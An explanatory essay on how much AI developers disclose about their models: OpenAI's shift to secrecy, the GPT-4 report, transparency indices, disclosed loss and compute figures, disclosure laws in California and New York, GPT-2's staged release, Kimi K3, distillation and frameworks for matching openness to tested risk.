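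OpenAI published these emails in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its original mission. Although OpenAI chose which emails to publish, they are good evidence that the founders planned for secrecy from the beginning and didn't invent the safety argument later to excuse it. The emails are also rather embarrassing, because OpenAI was using its openness to recruit researchers who didn't know that its leaders expected to give it up. The public learned of the plan in 2018, when OpenAI's charter said that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

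Sharing the benefits but not the science is a coherent idea. Patients benefit from medicines without knowing how to make them. But a regulator has usually inspected the factory, and nobody had that role for AI in 2016.

OpenAI kept publishing a great deal for some years. It held back the full GPT-2 for several months in 2019, but its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), the mix of training data and the computing power used. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 did not describe the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report's nearly 100 pages do include exam results, such as a score in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and a long account of the model's risks. One graph shows that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's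 performance from much smaller models, but it gives their computing power only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 used.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge the next day. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He considered competition a more important reason than safety in 2023, but expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

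Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI objected that people who don't know what a model learned from can't tell where it is likely to fail. The programmer Horace He soon found an example. GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems he gave it from before 2021 on a competitive-programming website, but none of ten recent ones. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor reported a similar drop, starting with problems from September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ended. The model had apparently memorised some of the older solutions. OpenAI had checked the training data for test questions by searching for matching runs of 50 characters, which would miss a reworded copy. Nobody outside the company could search the data more thoroughly.

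### Why a developer might keep its methods secret

Publishing a better training method makes everyone's chips more useful, including those of a rival or a hostile government. As with weights, the publisher cannot take the method back once others have it. A method may spread capability further than weights do, because a developer can use it to train the next model as well as the current one.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on whether a developer shares its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He expected most kinds of openness to do good in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. But he worried about openness when someone is close to building very advanced AI. A developer with a comfortable lead at that point can work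 slowly and carefully. If it has shared its methods, its rivals will be close behind, and it may lose the race if it adopts any safety measure that takes time.

The reasoning fits in a line. Suppose that the leader would be L months ahead if it shared nothing, and that rivals gain m months by following it. The leader can adopt a safety measure that takes d months and still stay ahead only if

d < L − m

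ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. With L = 13.5 and m = 7, the leader can delay for up to 6.5 months before the Chinese laboratories catch up. A ten-month safety programme would have fitted into the original 13.5-month lead, but it doesn't fit into the remaining 6.5 months.

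This is an upper limit on what secrecy about methods could achieve, because the seven months also include distillation, theft, and what researchers learn at parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk doesn't separate the contribution of published techniques from these. A leading developer might also spend the extra months extending its lead instead of working on safety, so Bostrom's argument supports secrecy only for a developer that would slow down.

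Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, since rivals who copy a safety technique make everyone safer. He was less sure about openness on capabilities. In *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model of competing teams that he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. But the model leaves out governments and treaties. With either, information about capabilities could reduce the danger, because enforcing a limit on capabilities requires measuring them.

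It can also be hard to publish safety findings without revealing the science behind them. From August to October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted many of the findings behind this conclusion. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, the company did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.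 Anthropic's reason is the one Bostrom would accept, but a claim of great public importance still rests on evidence the public can't see.

### Danger results that could guide an attacker

Criminals can learn from published tests of dangerous abilities which model to use and what to ask it. How much this helps them depends on how detailed the published results are. A statement that a model can assist with one stage of making a weapon warns governments and gives everyone else a small hint, but a list of the prompts that worked is closer to instructions.

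Scientists in other fields have published warnings about misuse without giving instructions for it. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, described how they had reversed one of their models so that it sought out toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. They published the number but not the list. Readers learned that such software could be misused, but they had to trust the company's predictions about the new molecules because nobody had made them.

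AI developers can do the same by publishing their method and overall scores while giving the questions and full answers only to a government institute or a vetted auditor. This argument justifies withholding particular prompts and procedures, but it doesn't justify a company hiding whether it ran the tests or that its model did alarmingly well on them.

### Results that outsiders can't check

Scientists normally describe an experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it, but others can't reproduce a model whose data and training method are secret. The computer scientist Anna Rogers argued in *Closed AI models make bad baselines* (2023) that reviewers shouldn't require researchers to compare their work with such models. If a closed model does better than a new method, the reason could be a better idea, more data or earlier exposure to the test questions, and researchers can't tell which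 from the comparison.

Companies also choose which tests to report and how to run them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the creation of the test and had access to most of the questions. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI, the research group that made FrontierMath, tested it in April 2025. The gap had an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. But for four months the public had a score that didn't describe the model OpenAI eventually released.

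People who lack internal data can misjudge AI progress in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that well-known forecasts exaggerated how long a task AI could complete in real work, and that records from inside OpenAI and Google now show this. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it hadn't released anything as detailed. Mowshowitz describes the opposite mistake. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably believe that progress was steady apart from one jump. The acceleration, which METR's own staff had not expected, became clear only when the data included models that Anthropic was using internally.

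The two findings are compatible, because AI could be improving faster than before and still be less useful in an office than its test scores suggest. Secrecy makes it harder to correct both people who are too alarmed about AI and people who are too relaxed, and it doesn't reliably push the public toward either view.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the largest developers on disclosure since 2023. Their index gives a company up to 100 points for publishing specific facts about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025.

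*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranks IBM first, with 95 points. The best-known American laboratories were in the middle of the table. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 points each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, neither published anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. Training data and computing power were among the subjects that companies in general disclosed least about.

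The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers revised their questions and assessed several companies, including xAI, for the first time. An average of 40 is still low, given that the index measures only whether companies have published information, and the researchers can't fully check whether that information is true.

Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Another result from the same index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, casts some doubt on this. On questions about how companies build their models, the four that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine. Four companies are a small sample, and IBM's very high score raises their average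 a lot. But business customers may still push companies to disclose more, because a bank that buys a model has lawyers who ask where the training data came from, which people who use a chatbot usually don't ask.

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below the average, although they had published the weights of important models.

### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released figures of a kind that leading laboratories had almost always kept private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

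loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems for OpenAI about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from e^(−0.99), or 37%, to e^(−0.76), or 47%.

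Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He published them because he wants developers to agree on a limit, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. This is the case that Bostrom left open, in which a company reveals its capabilities in the hope of slowing a race.

Two days later, METR had used the figures to make a previously impossible calculation. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed four and a half years to reduce its loss by 0.1 at the old rate, but would need about eight months at the new one. According to Radar Digital's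 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR's range for the speedup is four to ten times, and measures of what the models can do did not speed up as much.

The figures don't show why the change happened. AI might have begun to speed up its own development, which would be alarming because the process could feed on itself. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a more ordinary explanation should be considered first. Many people believed OpenAI had struggled with larger pre-training runs for two years, and its president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. A company that fixed an old problem and then used its idle computing power would produce the same bend in the graph, and the fast decline might soon end. OpenAI mostly agrees with this account. It credits the acceleration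 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. OpenAI's post doesn't include figures for the computing power behind each model, which would help to test this explanation.

Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without OpenAI's permission, because the test text is OpenAI's own private code. Microsoft got permission, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's announcement that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same text, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

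Microsoft could compare the results directly only because it divides text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one developer's software cuts a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and another's cuts it into 120. If the first model has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.75, they predict the passage equally well despite the second's lower loss per token, because both total losses are 90 (100 × 0.90 and 120 × 0.75). Microsoft suggested that developers report the loss per byte instead. They would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

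On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the loss curve of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

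| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different capability scores, because OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more training after pre-training. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. The test settings varied, so small differences in score mean little, but the settings would not easily explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

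IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's further warning that developers can manipulate a measure once they have a reason to. Independent checks would therefore matter more if a rule ever relied on loss. Kaplan proposes that auditors inside the laboratories verify such numbers, including those for models that nobody outside can use.

### Hidden computing power

Outsiders who want to know how much computing power a model took usually have to estimate it. The basic calculation is

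operations = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

Outsiders estimating how much computation went into training GPT-4 had a leak to work from. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis according to which OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran for 95 days at a third of their top speed, the training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and at half of top speed it took about 3.2 × 10^25. The chips' actual speed is unpublished, so the estimate can differ by about half depending on the speed assumed, even with unusually good information about the rest.

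There was no comparable leak for recent Claude models. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models anywhere. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Better methods had contributed more to the progress, and larger training runs less, than people assumed. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, which is why laboratories normally keep such figures secret, but he thought the public needed to know.

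The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another LessWrong user points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26 operations. The original post concludes that the disclosure about computing power strengthens the argument for keeping training methods secret. Some plans for an international agreement on AI would let researchers publish their methods freely, because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. Such a plan fails if good methods make a small cluster dangerous.

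California's lawmakers set the threshold for their rules on the most powerful models at 10^26 operations without knowing how many the leading models had used, because developers kept those figures secret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic, which supported the law, regarded this threshold as a starting point and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The European Union already uses 10^25 for its strictest duties.

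### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, must publish a short report whenever it releases a new model of that size. The report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether a risk is acceptable. With each new model, they must summarise the results of those tests and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

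These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these submissions from public-records requests, so the public doesn't get to read them.

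New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The two laws deal almost entirely with dangerous abilities, one of the four kinds of information. Neither requires a developer to publish its model's size, its training method, the computing power it used or its scores on ordinary tests. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a general summary of the training data, but not the data itself. The GPT-4 report would have needed little more than a few additions about catastrophic risk to comply with SB 53.

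A company may satisfy SB 53 with a summary, even on dangerous abilities. It can remove from its published documents anything it considers a trade secret or a threat to public safety or cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of removing it, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer in California may therefore decline to say how its model did on a particular biology test, but it breaks the law if it says the model did badly when it did well. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

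## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that isn't sure whether a model is dangerous can release it in stages instead of publishing everything at once or nothing at all. It publishes smaller or more restricted versions first and leaves time between steps to study the effects.

This delay is useful only if it teaches the developer something that could change the next step, or gives other people time to prepare. Somebody must actually do the studying or preparing, and nobody else may publish an equivalent model in the meantime. If D is the planned delay and E is the time until someone else publishes an equivalent, then

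protected time = min(D, E)

Suppose a developer delays releasing a model for a year so that hospitals can replace vulnerable software, which takes them six months. If a rival publishes a similar model after three months, the hospitals will be halfway through, and the remaining nine months of the delay will no longer protect anyone.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had about 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening in the same style for a page or more, better than any earlier model. But a good sample usually took a few tries, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

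OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first. In May it adopted the term "staged release" and published the next version.

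| Date in 2019 | Weights | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A standard legal agreement for sharing models privately |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

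OpenAI also gave the unreleased versions to outside researchers. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better articles, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects the work of a person and a model together. In later Cornell surveys, respondents rated the credibility of the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model.

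Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. They made versions for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 95 of the machine's posts and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so people wrote about 84% of the posts it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about 9%.

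OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases of it. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several of them also chose to withhold models. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model that writes and detects fake news. But later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-weight replica that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's planned delay lasted almost nine months, but it kept a model of that size from the public for only about six. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it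 wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

### The critics, and what the episode can show

Some researchers regarded the exercise as publicity. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post on it "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science because other researchers couldn't reproduce its results. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, welcomed the attempt at a gradual process but questioned whether the "fanfare" was warranted, according to MIT Technology Review. On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

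The accusation that OpenAI wanted publicity is hard to test, because a sincere warning also attracts attention. Anandkumar's complaint identifies a real problem. For most of the year, a scientist who wanted to check the full model's results had to become one of OpenAI's partners or pay to train a copy. But the problem was temporary, and OpenAI published a paper describing the model from the start.

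GPT-2's release shows that a company can carry out a staged release, that outsiders will do useful research during the delay, and that some rivals will voluntarily stage their own releases. It can't show that the delay prevented any harm. The apparent lack of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, that people had time to prepare, or that OpenAI failed to notice the misuse. The first explanation is the most likely because the model needed several tries to write a good page, so GPT-2 is weak evidence about models that can break into computers.

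OpenAI also never said in advance what finding would make it stop. It learned that extremists could adapt the model and that its detector wasn't good enough, and it published the full version anyway. This may have been the right decision for GPT-2, but a developer with a more dangerous model would need to set its criteria for stopping before the first release, when it has less reason to explain away bad findings.

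Another weakness of releasing smaller versions first is that watching people use them reveals little about the strongest model when abilities jump, as hacking did in the spring of 2026. A small version's record is informative only if the larger one is much the same but somewhat better, as it was on Cornell's credibility scores.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then be less afraid of losing access over unflattering results, and the board could bring in people the developer might not think to invite.

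### How much time a delay buys now

Most leading American developers have no plans to publish their best models' weights, so their protected time ends when someone else publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. AISI calls the lag before that happens a preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without the safeguards.

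Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many capability tests. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available, finds the last date on which no model was significantly better, and counts the days between the two dates. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, which was higher than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Judged by these scores alone, it was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

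Epoch's average lag for open models from January to May 2026 was four months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up whenever the difference in scores could plausibly be chance, so less precise tests make the lag look shorter. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher, the average would have been six months.

Others have used different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a public index from the company Artificial Analysis. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American government's figure for DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model the government had tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for hacking.

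| Source | Date of estimate | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Digital Watch | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
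| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The shortest lag figures are probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. Epoch also can't include unreleased closed models. And a short lag doesn't mean that two models are close in ability. GLM-5.2 reached 51 on yaroslavvb's index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

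Half a year is useful if defenders can patch most of the affected software in that time, but it isn't enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Even patching has become more urgent. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Developers already rated it highly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of models at building web pages. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of written answers, at a 40% lower price. On many other tests it came just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3,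 the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the launch added to an existing decline in American technology shares.

The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights were a very short staged release, and outsiders made some use of them. The British and American government institutes tested the hosted model together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs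 web pages' code in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so using about 20 of the flaws.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. In a staged release with agreed criteria, such a finding might have postponed the next step, but Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The company had a practical reason to publish them, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had no capacity for.

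In Washington, K3 became an argument against regulating American developers. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, answered that America had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and could win in AI the same way while dealing with particular risks. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets this to mean that China will pull ahead while America sets up approval requirements that Chinese companies don't face. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned instead that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

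Sacks has a point, because an American approval rule wouldn't have stopped Moonshot. But the hacking results suggest that restraint still gave defenders time. In late July the best open model was far behind the leading American ones, and GLM-5.3 didn't come close to Claude Mythos Preview until about a month later. Trusted defenders got four or five months of exclusive access to Mythos Preview before then, which is a short but useful head start.

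### Distillation, leaks and theft

A developer can shorten the lag by distillation. It sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to predict the answers, as with any other text. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error of finding good answers, so the imitator pays only for the requests. The imitator still needs a capable model to start from, and distillation teaches that model only what appears in the answers to its prompts.

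Nearly all developers distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over copying a competitor's model against its terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. In July American officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled leading American models to build Kimi K3, and threatened investigations and sanctions.

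China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the July accusation as baseless in fact and law, and called the American position a double standard and "AI hegemony" (Caixin Global, 2026). In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models but says that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both statements could be true if the ministry means that companies distil their own models, but that would not answer Anthropic's allegation about fraudulent accounts.

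Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to take seriously, but the company competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check its account records. The figures also don't show how much Moonshot gained. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges would total 17 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text that developers use to pre-train a large model. That could still matter a great deal in post-training, which needs much less text. Outsiders can't work out the gain from K3's published weights, because those don't include the training data.

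The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is worse at hacking than at other tasks. If the American models refused to write attacks, Moonshot would have had none to copy. Z.ai later trained GLM-5.3 for hacking, and K3's weakness could equally be because Moonshot had not done the same.

If a staged release begins with a hosted service, rivals can distill the full model from the first day by training their own models on its answers. OpenAI didn't face this problem with GPT-2's weights, because publishing a small version reveals little about a larger one. A developer can limit distillation by hiding the model's reasoning, banning suspicious accounts or admitting only selected customers.

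A leak can end a staged release. In 2022 the British company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so 12 days was too short to learn much. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later.

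Theft has a different effect, because a thief may prefer to keep the model secret. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, it no longer has to wait for the release, while small-time criminals wait as long as before. The public then sees no sign that the delay has failed against the most capable attackers.

### Why one developer's restraint may not hold

The more developers can build a dangerous model, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. Suppose that five rivals could publish an equivalent within six months, and that each has a 20% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is

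(1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 0.33

The first group to publish a model is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, because one mistaken group can override the caution of all the others.

*Beyond the Binary* gives a possible example from May 2025. That month, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on one general capability index, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index, at 142.2 for R1 and 143.4 for Opus 4. Neither index measures weapons knowledge, so the comparison shows that the companies had different standards, but not that R1 was equally dangerous.

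China's government has so far encouraged open models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated K3, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) notes that the launch coincided with a speech by Xi Jinping at the country's main AI conference. China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses, but it does not ask anyone to withhold a model. *Beyond the Binary* raises the possibility that the government will eventually restrict open releases to protect strategic interests. It might do so once Chinese models lead the world, because publishing them would then give away an advantage.

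Companies can also move away from open releases without government pressure. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba became known in AI for its open models. It lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, the same way. Less than a year earlier, *Beyond the Binary* had described Meta as the most consistent supporter of open weights among the leading American developers.

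American policy has been similarly mixed. The Trump administration wants American open models to succeed abroad, but it has considered action against Chinese ones. *Beyond the Binary* predicted that the United States might encourage open weights below some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national-security assets. Anyone could then download the less advanced models, and the effect on safety would depend on how dangerous those models had become.

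### Matching openness to tested risk

Several proposals would replace each developer's judgement with shared levels of openness. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and published in February 2026, proposes that developers publish a model only as openly as tests show to be safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. Models that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would be available only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank's medical data is. Other researchers could use a sandbox, where they could run experiments on a model without copying its weights. The most dangerous models might never qualify for any kind of open release.

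The comparison with medical data is useful but imperfect. A biobank can punish a researcher who leaks patients' records, and the records don't help strangers attack anyone. One leaked copy of a dangerous model, however, could permanently end the protection that vetting provides, as Meta's experience with Llama suggests. The sandbox is therefore safer than the vetted download, though less convenient for research. *Beyond the Binary* leaves it to government safety institutes and other specialists to set the thresholds.

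The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, has three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has altered to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protection | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer a hosted service while evaluating the weights |
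| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

To place a model in a zone, an assessor considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model is too dangerous when the risk from the first three outweighs society's resilience. A model can therefore move from yellow to green without changing, because people have patched their software or DNA suppliers have started screening orders. This is a good reason to release models in stages, since the length of the delay then depends on the progress of the defences rather than on a date.

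The framework relies on overall judgement rather than a formula, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai also had a conflict of interest, because it helped write rules for its own products. The framework cites the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example because vetted security partners tested the model before the public could download it, but it doesn't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. A model belongs in the green zone only if altered copies are acceptably safe, and Anthropic's tests give strong reason to doubt this for GLM-5.3.

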